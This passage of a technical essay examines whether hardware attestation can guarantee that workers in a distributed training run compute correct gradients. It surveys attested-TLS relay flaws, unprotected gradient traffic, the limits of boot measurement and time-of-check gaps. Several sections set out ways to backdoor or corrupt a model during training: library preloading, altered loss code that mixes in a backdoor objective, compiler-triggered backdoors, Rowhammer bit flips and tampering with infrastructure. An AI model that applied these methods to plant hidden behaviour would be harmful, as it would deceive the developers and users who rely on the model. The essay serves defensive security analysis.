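*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, a company that sells confidential-computing software, attributes the flaw to timing. The server produces its report during the handshake, before the key that encrypts the application's data exists. To see why this matters in a simplified comparison, let K be the server's temporary public key, and let E be a value that both sides derive from the secrets of one session. TLS provides such values through a function called an exporter.

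- Report tied to the key: signature over (measurements, nonce, H(K))
- Report tied to the session: signature over (measurements, nonce, H(E))

Anyone who steals the private half of K can use the first report in a session of their own. The second report fails there, because the session between the key server and X has a different E from any session that worker 17 took part in. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list from the people who found the attacks, states that evidence can still be relayed unless exporters bind it to the connection.

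Designers have tried other bindings. The people who found the flaw tested seven, and SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none prevented the attack. Cocos AI had redesigned its protocol in version 0.7.0, but that did not prevent it either. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Positive Technologies lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and knew of no repaired version at the time of its entry. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as up-to-date firmware and stricter checks on the report, but no complete workaround.

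The likely remedy is to attest after the handshake, once the session's secrets exist. The August version of the IETF draft says this "may prevent relay attacks" and finds that a newer proposal for attestation inside the handshake is still vulnerable. In September, the draft still said that attestation inside the handshake might never achieve strong binding on its own. A product described as "attested TLS" may not include attestation after the handshake, but developers who need attested connections now can add it themselves.

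Session binding shows that the attested machine holds the session, but any machine with the approved image would pass, including one that belongs to somebody else. SC Media's account stresses that the protocol checks a server's software and not its location. OpenCVE recommends that both ends also present certificates from a recognized authority. If the training company is that authority and issues one certificate to each machine it has installed, the key server can require worker 17's certificate. An attacker would then need worker 17's long-term key as well as its temporary one to impersonate worker 17.

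### Gradients in transit

After worker 17 joins the run, its gradients still have to reach the other workers unchanged. The encrypted channel Intel describes connects a virtual machine to its GPU, not to other workers. PyTorch doesn't protect traffic between workers by default either. Its security policy warns that, for speed, its distributed-training functions send messages unencrypted and do not check who is taking part, and that they are meant only for internal networks. Unless the operator adds protection, someone who can alter traffic on the network can change the gradients even if every worker computed them correctly.

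For example, four workers add up the first entry of their gradients around a ring, with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The running sum should go from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.2, which gives an average of 0.3. An attacker on the cable between the third and fourth workers replaces 0.9 with −1.5. The fourth worker adds 0.3 and gets −1.2, so the average becomes −0.3 and the weight moves in the wrong direction, even if all four machines have valid attestation reports.

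Workers can prevent this by adding an authentication code to each message. The code depends on the message and on a secret key that the two neighbors share, so a changed message no longer matches its code. A message counter stops an attacker from resending a valid message from an earlier step. The workers can use server certificates like Google's to agree on the keys. Computing and checking the codes adds work for every message, and in the earlier eight-GPU example each GPU sends about 448 megabytes per update.

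Authenticating the connection does not ensure that the sum sent over it is correct. If the third worker sends −1.5, its message carries a valid code, and the fourth worker cannot tell that the sum should have been 0.9. A single worker in a ring can thus misrepresent the contributions of earlier workers as well as its own. Detecting this would require a further measure, such as signing each gradient before the summing begins.

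### Records of physical custody

Since a valid report can come from a processor on an attacker's workbench, a verifier may also want to know who has the hardware. The Ritual engineer treats custody as a separate property from memory encryption and software measurement. In the essay's example, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone with a suitable Intel server can boot it in a basement. The resulting TDX report looks the same as one from Google's data center, because Google does not sign anything that ties the processor to its premises. Microsoft's Azure provides that link through a certificate for the virtual TPM, but the underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's system.

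Intel has published a more general mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data center's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The verifier checks that the processor's identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation report. The scheme is optional, and Intel had not released the tools for it when the essay appeared. Chuang and colleagues propose a simpler version, a list of individual processors that the user knows to be in secure places. A company that trains on its own servers can draw up this list as it installs them and include the identifiers of their TPMs and GPUs.

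With such a list, a forger can't buy a server, extract its key at home and join the run, because the forged reports would identify a processor that the company never installed. The list doesn't help if someone extracts the key from worker 17. By the essay's estimate, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes of access, and the forged reports would then carry the identifier of a listed processor that is still in its rack. The operator would have to suspect the theft before it could respond with a factory reset, which under Intel's scheme gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement.

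## Which code the boot measurement covers, and tampered runtime libraries

If worker 17's report is genuine and comes from worker 17, the developer knows that the machine booted the components listed in the report. Premise 3 requires the list to include all the code that determines the gradient, and that code to be right. But most of the code that computes a gradient starts after the kernel, and standard reports don't include it.

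### The software between power-on and a gradient

A confidential virtual machine's launch measurement covers its initial image, which is typically just the virtual firmware, according to *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024). Developers can extend the measurement through measured direct boot. They embed the hashes of the kernel and a few related items in the firmware, which checks what it loads against them. Because the hashes are part of the firmware, the launch measurement covers them too.

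*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists what a typical launch of this kind measures: the firmware, the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small file system the kernel uses before it opens the main disk), the kernel's command line (its start-up settings) and the initial state of the processor. The measurement leaves out anything the machine loads later, such as file systems on disk or code from the network. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) explains that Intel TDX has one register for the hash of the virtual firmware and four more registers, which software can only extend, for later stages.

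The table below is for a worker that keeps its training software on an ordinary disk. The CPU-side report is either a TPM quote or a report from a confidential virtual machine after a measured boot. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs.

| Layer | What it does | In the CPU-side report? | In the H100's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Prepares the hardware and loads the next stage | Yes | No |
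| Boot loader | Loads the kernel | Yes, if the machine uses one | No |
| Kernel, initial RAM disk, command line | Run the machine and give programs access to files and devices | Yes, with a full measured boot | No |
| GPU driver | Passes data and commands to the GPU | Only if it is in a measured image | No |
| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the GPU | Only as a file in a measured image | Yes |
| CUDA libraries | Supply GPU routines, for example for multiplying matrices | No | No |
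| Communication library | Adds up the workers' gradients | No | No |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Works out the derivatives and calls the libraries | No | No |
| Compiler output | Replaces some of the framework's steps with faster code | No | No |
| Training script | Defines the model, the loss and the sequence of steps | No | No |
| Environment variables | Set options and tell programs where to find libraries | No | No |

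Some descriptions of the launch measurement, such as the one in *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), also include programs outside the kernel and even the deployed application. That is accurate if the developer packs all of them into the initial image, but not if the worker reads PyTorch from an ordinary disk. Two workers with "launch attestation" can therefore differ greatly in how much of their training software it covers.

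### What the H100's report contains

NVIDIA has published little about the inner workings of its confidential-computing system. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed it from patents, talks, experiments and the source code of its one open component. By their account, a check of an H100 goes as follows:

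1. A verifier inside the virtual machine collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. Three come from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of that one.
2. The GPU signs a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one item, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card.
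3. The verifier uses these versions to fetch the matching manifests from NVIDIA. A manifest is a signed file that lists the allowed hashes.
4. The verifier compares each record with the allowed values. If one doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

This protects the GPU's firmware well. Someone who alters a firmware file on worker 17's disk can't get the GPU to run it, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware also prevents changes to the firmware from the time it loads until the next reset. The verifier can use the manifests to reject old versions that NVIDIA signed but that have known flaws.

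The routines that multiply matrices belong to the CUDA libraries, not the firmware, and the virtual machine sends them to the GPU over an encrypted channel during training. NVIDIA says the virtual machine also signs them. But a tampered library inside the virtual machine can send its own routines the same way, and the GPU's report would not change, because it describes firmware and settings.

### A modified driver that passed the check

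According to a thread on NVIDIA's forum titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel. The GPU still passed the comparison with the manifests, even though one of them is for the "driver" and NVIDIA describes attestation as a check of the GPU and its "associated driver, firmware, and microcode".

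A reply in the thread explains why. Some of the GPU's firmware is stored on the card, and the driver loads the rest from files when it starts. The "driver" measurements are hashes of the firmware that the driver loads. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel module directly.

This was one test by one person, but it fits Gu and colleagues' account, in which the GPU signs hashes of its own firmware and configuration. The kernel module runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot independently inspect it.

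The module negotiates the master secret from which the virtual machine and the GPU derive all the keys for their encrypted channel, and it passes keys to the rest of the CUDA software. A modified module on worker 17 could use those keys to change data or commands on their way to the GPU, and the GPU would accept them. The developer in the thread concluded that the CPU-side attestation should check the module, and suggested two Linux features for this, dm-verity and the Integrity Measurement Architecture.

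### How a changed library alters the gradient

Large programs rarely contain all the code they run. When a program starts, the system finds the libraries the program needs and connects its calls to the functions in them. If someone puts a different library first in the search order, the program calls that one instead, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

Gu and colleagues used this technique to study the closed-source part of the CUDA driver that runs outside the kernel. It relies on OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so they preloaded their own version of OpenSSL. The driver then called their version for encryption, which let them see the keys it was using. They controlled the machine, so this was not a break-in, but it shows that a library above the measured layers can be replaced without changing the program that calls it. On Linux, preloading a library only requires setting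 one environment variable, LD_PRELOAD.

A replaced mathematics library can change a gradient in the same way. Suppose a model with one weight, w = 1, predicts w·x, and the loss on an example is ½(w·x − y)². The gradient for one example is then (w·x − y)·x. A batch contains the examples x = 2, y = 3 and x = 1, y = 2, whose gradients are −2 and −1, so the correct average is −1.5. If a tampered averaging routine leaves out the last gradient but still divides by 2, it returns −2/2 = −1. The training script still specifies the same calculation, and every file that the boot report covers still has its approved hash. With a tampered communication library, worker 17 could also compute −1.5 correctly but send −1 to the other workers.

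An attacker who wants more than a damaged model can target the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, an early study of such attacks, changed only the code that computes it. Their aim was a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular feature of the input triggers. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model. During training, the altered code makes poisoned examples from the normal ones and returns a mixed loss:

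mixed loss = α₀ · (normal loss) + α₁ · (backdoor loss)

The rest of the program then computes the gradient of the mixed loss as usual. A badly chosen mixture would spoil either the model's normal task or the backdoor, so during training the code recalculates the weights α₀ and α₁, which add up to 1, to make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if the normal gradient is (0.3, −0.3) and the backdoor's is (−0.1, −0.5), the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The combined gradient is then (0.18, −0.36), which doesn't look unusual, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate.

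Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the method to make a face-counting model covertly recognize particular people. In another test, a model classified every review that mentioned a certain name as positive. They did not change the optimizer, the model's architecture or the training settings. They also found that in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories of the time, the tests for the loss checked only its dimensions, not its values. In one of them, transformers, the loss computation is part of the library's model code, so an attacker could alter it there without changing a developer's own training script.

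One such gradient among 1,024 would have little effect, but if every worker loads the altered library, the whole average shifts toward the backdoor.

### Compilers

*ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor as it translates a model into faster machine code. In its image and text tests, the backdoor always worked and did not reduce the model's normal accuracy. The paper reports no differences in the top-level structure of the compiled program for an infected language model. It argues that such a backdoor is generally impractical to find in the compiled model without already knowing the exact attack.

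Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with official compilers, which reorder arithmetic to save time and so change the rounding. Compilation changed the outputs of ordinary models by less than about a millionth, but the researchers designed models that amplify such differences. These models showed no backdoor before compilation, and four detection tools found nothing. After compilation, the backdoor worked every time across six models and three compilers. The researchers also searched 100 popular public models that nobody had tampered with and found 31 with inputs that could act as natural triggers.

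Both studies concern the predictions of finished models, so neither shows a compiler corrupting a gradient. But they show that approving a model's source code doesn't guarantee how the compiled code will behave. The differences that Chen and colleagues exploited could also be smaller than the tolerance τ.

Some of the machine code used in training doesn't exist when the worker boots. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, works while the program is running (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*). It records the operations in a model, combines and rearranges them, and generates code for the processor or the GPU. A boot report can't contain a hash of code that worker 17 generates an hour later, so at best it can identify the compiler.

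### Hash trees over the disk

The simplest way to extend the measurements is to cover the disk. The Linux feature dm-verity does this with a hash tree. When the developer builds the disk image, a tool hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, is left.

A small example has four blocks with the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 8. The toy rule from earlier combines two hashes a and b into the remainder of 7a + b after division by 101. The first pair gives 28 and the second gives 16, and combining these gives a root of 10. If someone changes the third block, which contains a piece of a CUDA library, so that its hash becomes 31, the second pair gives 23 and the root becomes 17. To check the third block, the kernel needs only that block, its neighbor's hash (8), the hash of the other pair (28) and the root. It can therefore check each block as a program reads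 it, without rereading the whole disk. With dm-verity's usual blocks of 4,096 bytes, each of which can hold 128 hashes, a tree over a 20-gigabyte image has four levels.

The root then has to get into the attestation report. *SNPGuard* (2024) describes a tool for AMD machines that puts the root on the kernel's command line, which a measured direct boot covers. The dstack design for Intel TDX builds the root into a single file with the kernel, and the machine measures that file at boot. Either way, one hash in worker 17's report would cover the driver, the CUDA libraries, PyTorch and the training script, as long as they are all on the protected disk. If someone swaps one of these files on the disk after day 0, the kernel detects the change when it next reads the altered blocks.

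The disk has to be read-only, which *SNPGuard* notes is unacceptable for some applications. A training worker needs somewhere to write its logs, saved weights and compiler output. The SNPGuard tool copies some files to a temporary file system in memory, where the hash tree no longer protects them. An environment variable can also direct a program to a library in a writable location. The operator therefore has to protect the disk and also restrict where programs may load code from. The hash tree also doesn't cover changes to code already in memory.

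### Measuring files as they load

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a part of the kernel that works on writable disks. It hashes files as programs open or run them and records the hashes in a log and a TPM register, as the firmware does during boot. Unlike the boot measurements, this register keeps changing during the run, so a new report from worker 17 on day 40 would include the hash of a library that the worker first loaded on day 20.

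Keylime points out that IMA records what a file contained when a program accessed it, so it can't guarantee that the file hasn't changed since. Any program can also add false entries to the log, because the TPM doesn't check who sends them. But, as with the boot log, an attacker can't remove an entry that IMA has already made. The verifier has to check the kernel's own measurement before relying on the log.

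IMA's settings determine which files it measures. The Python interpreter reads a training script as data, so a rule that measures only programs and shared libraries would miss the script and the large part of PyTorch that is written in Python.

If an attacker takes over the kernel, IMA's later entries cannot be trusted. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) therefore moves the measurement into a more privileged layer that the kernel cannot modify, inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. Before Linux makes part of a file executable, it sends a request to this layer, which hashes the code, looks up the hash in a signed policy, and allows or refuses the request. The design still relies on the kernel to send these requests faithfully.

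These checks slow down loading. With enforcement on, starting a program took 1.11 times as long when its code was 4 kilobytes and 9.19 times as long when its code was 1 megabyte. Loading 16 libraries took about 2.6 times as long. The delay should matter little to a worker that loads most of its libraries once and then trains for 60 days.

The design works less well with code compiled during training. It blocks code that a program generates in memory without a file, and its policy wouldn't include a library that worker 17 had just compiled. The CPU treats GPU routines as data and never runs them, so a check on executable memory could miss much of the code that computes the gradient.

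### Measured containers and settings

Many operators package a program with its libraries in a container image, which has a single hash of its own. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system in which each machine checks this hash against a signed list before it starts a container. The software that assigns work to machines can request any image, but the machine starts only those on the list. The component that checks the hash is part of the attested system, and the machine's combined report includes evidence from its GPUs. If someone changes a CUDA library in worker 17's image, the hash changes and the container doesn't start.

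A container's hash doesn't include environment variables or folders added when it starts. One way to cover them is to use a 64-byte field in AMD's report that the virtual machine can fill with any data. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the machine can write a longer list of claims, hash it and put the hash in this field. A 32-byte hash leaves room for a 32-byte nonce. A small launch program on worker 17 could list the hashes of the script and settings file and every environment variable, then start training with exactly those. The processor signs whatever the machine puts in the field, so the list is only as reliable as the launch program, which therefore has to be in the measured image.

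*EnclaveX* (2026) also adds an application measurement to the CPU and GPU reports. In its test with a minimal program that exits immediately, the extra step lengthened attestation by about 1%. This figure doesn't include any effect on training speed.

### Where the approved hash comes from

With these extensions, the verifier can learn the hash of almost every file worker 17 uses. But the approved hashes may come from a tampered build system, so a file can contain malicious code that isn't in the source developers reviewed.

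Reproducible builds can help reveal libraries that were tampered with during compilation. If the same source, libraries and tools always produce exactly the same file, several independent parties can build PyTorch and compare their hashes with the published one. An attacker would have to compromise all of them to go unnoticed. Arko and Asad explain that this is hard in practice because compilers insert the date and time, linkers record folder names, and parallel builds finish their parts in varying order. A single component that doesn't build reproducibly breaks the guarantee for everything that includes it. Nix, a build system that fixes the exact version of every source file and tool, removes many of these differences, but a compiler can still produce different output from the same inputs.

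Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, runs the build once inside a confidential virtual machine and relies on attestation instead of repeated builds. The machine records the source version, the libraries, the tools and the hash of the result, and its processor signs a report that contains the hash of this record. Anyone can check the signature without rebuilding. Kettle's own software is reproducible, so a verifier can rebuild it from public source and confirm the expected launch measurement.

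An attested build depends on the same hardware that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked, and Kettle excludes physical attacks from its scope. A developer could use reproducible builds for the components that allow them and attested builds for the rest.

### Code that was wrong before its approval

Both methods tie a file to its source. Arko and Asad state that attestation proves where software came from and how it was built, "not software intent". If a contributor adds the altered loss code to a library and the reviewers miss it, every honest build will include it, the developer will approve the hash, and all 1,024 workers will pass.

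Attestation doesn't catch accidental bugs either. Li and colleagues examined 296 bug reports from a single year that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority. In 57 of them, torch.compile produced wrong results without an error message. One such bug kept OLMo, a language model, from converging in training. Five existing testing tools together detected only about a third of the known bugs in the study's benchmark. The team's own tool found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

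Similar bugs occur in distributed training code. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) detected 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. One known bug selected the wrong numbers to represent some words when several GPUs shared a layer. The loss looked almost normal at first and took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% from a correct program's loss. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model before training, examined 18 silent errors from an earlier collection and found that the tool could not detect 15 of them, including errors in transfers between GPUs, distributed-training code and compilers.

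Testing can find some of this before approval. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) mentions numerical gradient checks, which estimate the gradient from the loss alone:

gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

In the one-weight example, the average loss is 0.485125 at w = 1.01 and 0.515125 at w = 0.99. The difference is −0.03, and dividing by 0.02 gives −1.5, so the check would expose the library that returned −1. But it wouldn't expose Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, which changes the loss itself, so the gradient is correct for the altered loss.

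Comparing results with those of an independent program is a stronger check. TTrace gives a distributed program and a trusted single-GPU version the same weights and data, runs one training step and compares the intermediate results. It sets its tolerance by running the trusted version twice, the second time with rounding-sized changes to the inputs. The comparison can still miss a bug in a library that both programs use, or malicious code that isn't active during the test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code can stay inactive until the loss falls below a chosen threshold, so a test on an untrained model might miss it.

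If the developer has kept the attestation records, it can use the hashes to identify which workers loaded the bad version once somebody discovers the fault. The developer can then work out when that version entered the run and go back to weights saved before that.

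## Exploits after boot

Even if worker 17's report is true, comes from worker 17 and covers all its training software, Premise 4 also requires that software to be unaltered in memory when the worker computes a gradient weeks later. A measurement describes code at the moment of hashing, and an attacker can change the code afterwards. This is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. Worker 17's code is checked on day 0 and then used every ten seconds for 60 days.

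### Why a new report gives the same answer

On day 3, an attacker breaks into worker 17 and overwrites part of the training program in memory, so that it returns altered gradients. In the toy version of the extend rule, the boot register holds 24. Only an extension or a restart can change that value, and overwriting the program involves neither. If the verifier asks for reports on day 0 and day 40, the TPM signs:

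- Day 0: signature over (24, first nonce)
- Day 40: signature over (24, second nonce)

Both attestation reports pass without the attacker having to forge or block anything. The worker sends 8,640 gradients a day, and 492,480 of its 518,400 gradients (95%) come after the break-in.

Sealed keys don't help either, because worker 17 unsealed them at boot and still has them in memory. Measuring files as they load would record a new library the attacker opened from disk, but not a direct change to memory.

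### Recent or deep corruption

Measurement can't prevent corruption and can at best detect it. This is the starting point of Rowe, in *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement*, a mathematical study of systems in which some components measure others. In the model, an attacker can corrupt any component except the root of trust, and can repair it again to avoid detection. An intact measurer always detects a corrupted target, provided that the software the measurer relies on is also intact. Otherwise, the attacker can make the target look clean. The components that have to be intact for a measurement of component o are therefore:

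D(o) = the measurers of o + everything those measurers rely on to run properly

If a hashing tool measures worker 17's training program and relies on the kernel to read memory, D(training program) contains the tool and the kernel.

Rowe proves a "recent or deep" theorem about systems that measure their deeper components first. An attacker can hide a corrupted component in such a system only by having recently corrupted one of that component's dependencies or by corrupting something even deeper.

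The order of the checks matters because an attacker can repair a component before it is checked. Suppose the attacker altered both the kernel and the training program on day 3, and on day 40 a protected component can check the kernel and a tool can hash the program. If the kernel check comes first, the attacker has to repair the kernel beforehand and corrupt it again in the short time before the tool hashes the program. If the tool hashes the program first, the altered kernel can give it a clean copy, and the attacker then needs only one quick repair before the kernel check. Rowe suggests that repairing a component may be easier than corrupting it.

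A measured boot makes its checks in the right order, but only at start-up. An attacker has the rest of the run to corrupt the kernel or the program, and doesn't need to touch anything below them.

### Ways into a running worker

Training programs read many files from elsewhere, including saved weights, and some file formats can run code when opened. PyTorch has traditionally saved models in one of these formats, Python's pickle. Since version 2.6, its loader has accepted only a restricted set of data types by default. In versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even with that restriction on. Such code runs with the training program's permissions, so it can change the gradients.

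An attacker can try to take over the whole machine through a flaw in the GPU driver. The driver's kernel module accepts requests from ordinary programs, so a bug in handling those requests can give a program control of the kernel.

Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware*, a post by the firmware security vendor Eclypsium, describes flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers. A remote attacker could use these flaws to install a lasting backdoor in the controller's firmware, then use it to control all the server's software and the training data. Because the controller runs its own firmware, the measurements of the main boot may not reveal the backdoor even after a restart.

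### GPU memory attacks

Rowhammer attacks change memory without writing to it. A program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows, which may belong to another program. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The researchers considered the effect of flipping one bit in the exponent of a model's weight. In the BF16 format, such a flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

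GPUHammer produced only 16 bit flips per gigabyte, and turning on the card's error correction stopped it. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes GPUThor, a later attack developed by a team at the same university. With error correction off, the team produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the four cards they attacked, the RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000.

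The cards' error correction repairs one flipped bit in a protected chunk of memory and detects two. If three flip, it can change the data to a wrong value without raising an error. The team hammered one section of an A6000's memory for a day with error correction on, causing 11 detected errors and one silent one. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset. Operators would notice a training worker that crashed every two hours, and the researchers advise them to monitor the error counters.

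On the RTX A6000, the team also gained root access, meaning full administrative control of the server. For this step they reused exploit code from GPUBreach, an earlier attack that also took control of the server. The attacker only needs to be able to run an ordinary program on the GPU. In a training cluster, that program could belong to another customer sharing the card, or it could be malicious code that a worker has loaded from a file.

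All four cards are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) covers two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which their discoverers say work against the RTX 6000, another workstation card. The GPUThor team's list of vulnerable cards includes no data-center GPU. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory instead of GDDR6, so these results don't show that a typical large training run is at risk. But some of NVIDIA's data-center cards, such as the A40, use GDDR6, and operators who train on them have more reason to worry.

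### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how an attacker who compromises the infrastructure beneath an AI model could affect its reasoning. Garland (2026) adds in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that traditional security controls would not reveal the compromise. Geller (2026) summarizes Eclypsium's report in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. A running model depends on software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices, and an attacker who tampers with any of them could change the model's weights. The host machine is the easiest target. A small change could, for example, bias a coding model toward weaker certificate checks or an unsafe library.

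The research concerns deployed models. Training workers have the same layers beneath the model, so an attacker can get in the same ways, but the consequences differ. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so its operator could periodically hash them in memory and compare the result with the original file's hash. During training the weights change at every step, so the developer has no reference value prepared in advance.

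In the earlier one-weight model with w = 1, the examples (x = 2, y = 3) and (x = 1, y = 2) give an average gradient of −1.5. If an attacker changes w to 1.2 in worker 17's memory, the two gradients become −1.2 and −0.8, and the worker sends their average, −1.0. Every worker then applies the same averaged update, so worker 17's copy of w stays 0.2 too high and its later gradients are also computed from the wrong weight.

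In simple data-parallel training, every worker should hold an identical copy of the weights, so comparing hashes across workers would expose the altered copy, unless the attacker also controls what worker 17 reports. The comparison wouldn't expose an altered gradient, because that changes every copy in the same way.

### What a confidential virtual machine blocks

A confidential virtual machine protects a worker from the host, but not from its own software. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that Linux inside such a machine is just as vulnerable to malicious inputs and rootkits (malware that hides in the kernel) as it is elsewhere.

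| Route | What the attacker gains | Does a confidential virtual machine block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file of saved weights | Control of the training program | No, because the program opens the file inside the machine |
| GPU driver flaw, reached from a program on the worker | Control of the worker's kernel | No, because the driver runs inside the machine too |
| Management controller flaw | Control of the host and possibly its firmware | Mostly, because the host can't read or change the machine's memory |
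| GPUThor, launched from outside the machine | Control of the host | It would protect the machine's memory, but not the memory of the attacked GPU |

The protection in the last two rows fails if the attacker can also break the confidential virtual machine, as the Mior team did. The GPUs in the GPUThor tests predate confidential computing on GPUs, so the protected environment can't include them.

None of these routes changes the boot registers while the worker is running. To find an intruder before the next restart, the developer needs evidence that the worker produces during the run.

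### Recording every change to the code

The obvious remedy is to measure the code again and again. But malware that finishes its work between two checks and then restores the original code goes unnoticed. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, calculate how often a small device would have to check itself to prevent this. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles, and one check of 4 kilobytes of code takes 3.6 million. The device has to start a new check before a million cycles have passed, so the share of time left for useful work is less than

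1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) ≈ 21.7%

Security against malware that runs only between checks can be defined as a game between a verifier and an attacker. The verifier chooses a start time t₀ and requests a report at a later time t₁. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the report even though the code differed from the approved version at any moment between t₀ and t₁. Periodic checks don't meet this definition if malware can run and remove itself between two checks.

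Their design, RATA, adds a small hardware module that works as follows:

1. The module watches the processor's signals for any write to the memory that holds the program.
2. When a write occurs, the module stores the current time in a location that software can't change.
3. The device's signed report covers both the program and the stored time.
4. The verifier accepts the report only if the program is the approved one and the last change came before t₀.

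If worker 17 had a module that recorded when its code was last changed, an attacker who altered the program on day 3 and restored it on day 39 would leave day 39 as the recorded time, because restoring the original code is also a write. A second version of the module, for devices without a reliable clock, stores the verifier's latest challenge instead of the time.

RATA adds between 1.4% and 4.8% to the logic and registers of the small processors it was designed for, depending on the version, and it doesn't slow the device down. It can make later checks of a 4-kilobyte program about ten times shorter, because a device whose code hasn't changed can report on the 32-byte record alone. Its designers used automated tools to prove that the module follows its specification.

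That hardware is a microcontroller with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, which runs code only from a dedicated program memory. A training server has far more memory and keeps code and data in the same chips. It also creates new code during the run, for example with torch.compile, so the last change would often be recent for legitimate reasons. The developer would need another way to decide which changes were acceptable, and would also need a similar module in the GPU.

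RATA also does not track changes to data, and its threat model excludes attacks that cause hardware faults. A Rowhammer attack, for example, flips bits in memory without writing to the affected address, so RATA's module would not record the change.

### Checking the running kernel

Thomas and colleagues take a different approach, which works with ordinary Linux computers. They specify their checks in Copland, a language for describing which component measures which, where and in what order. A toolkit called Maestro turns the description into working software. Their test system was a computer that filters email on its way from a restricted network to an open one. A check goes as follows:

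1. At boot, the TPM's registers record the bootloader, the kernel and the security policies. The TPM will use its signing key only if these registers have the approved values. The firmware that starts the boot is the root of trust, so the design assumes that nobody has altered it.
2. When the verifier requests a check, a tool called the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) inspects the running kernel. It examines the loaded code and the tables of addresses that a rootkit typically has to change to stay in control.
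3. Other tools then measure the security policy and the application's program and configuration files.
4. The TPM signs the results together with the verifier's nonce.

The system checks the kernel before the components that depend on it, in line with Rowe's theorem. A full check took 5.48 seconds on average, and LKIM accounted for 5.05 of them. With a check every 15 seconds, the computer handled 82,956 messages in ten minutes instead of 84,060, a loss of 1.3%. Building the Linux kernel from source, a heavier test, took 2.3% longer. These figures come from a four-core desktop computer, and the slowdown on a server full of GPUs could be different.

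When the team loaded a malicious module into the kernel, the next LKIM check detected it. The system also detected a replaced security policy and altered versions of each part of the email application. If worker 17 ran these checks, they would detect a similar kernel attack on day 3 within about 20 seconds, after the worker had sent roughly two gradients instead of 492,480.

But the system doesn't inspect the memory of ordinary programs. Thomas and colleagues avoid needing to by starting a new process for every message, so a malicious message can't affect how the computer handles the next one. For any long-lived service with untrusted inputs, they advise rechecking memory during operation, which they describe as delicate work that depends on the program's source code. A training program that runs for weeks is such a service. If a malicious file of saved weights altered only the program's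 memory, worker 17 would still pass every check, because its kernel would be intact and its files on disk would match.

LKIM also gets its information from the kernel it is checking, so a rootkit designed to evade LKIM could supply false information. The team confirmed that a corrupted kernel can switch off the feature that protects LKIM's own program file. They exclude attackers who tailor their methods in this way and those fast enough to corrupt a component at a chosen moment during a check. A formal analysis found no other successful attack within their model. Against tailored rootkits, they propose, but have not built, a version of LKIM that runs at a separate privilege level inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, where it could read the kernel's memory directly and the kernel couldn't alter it.

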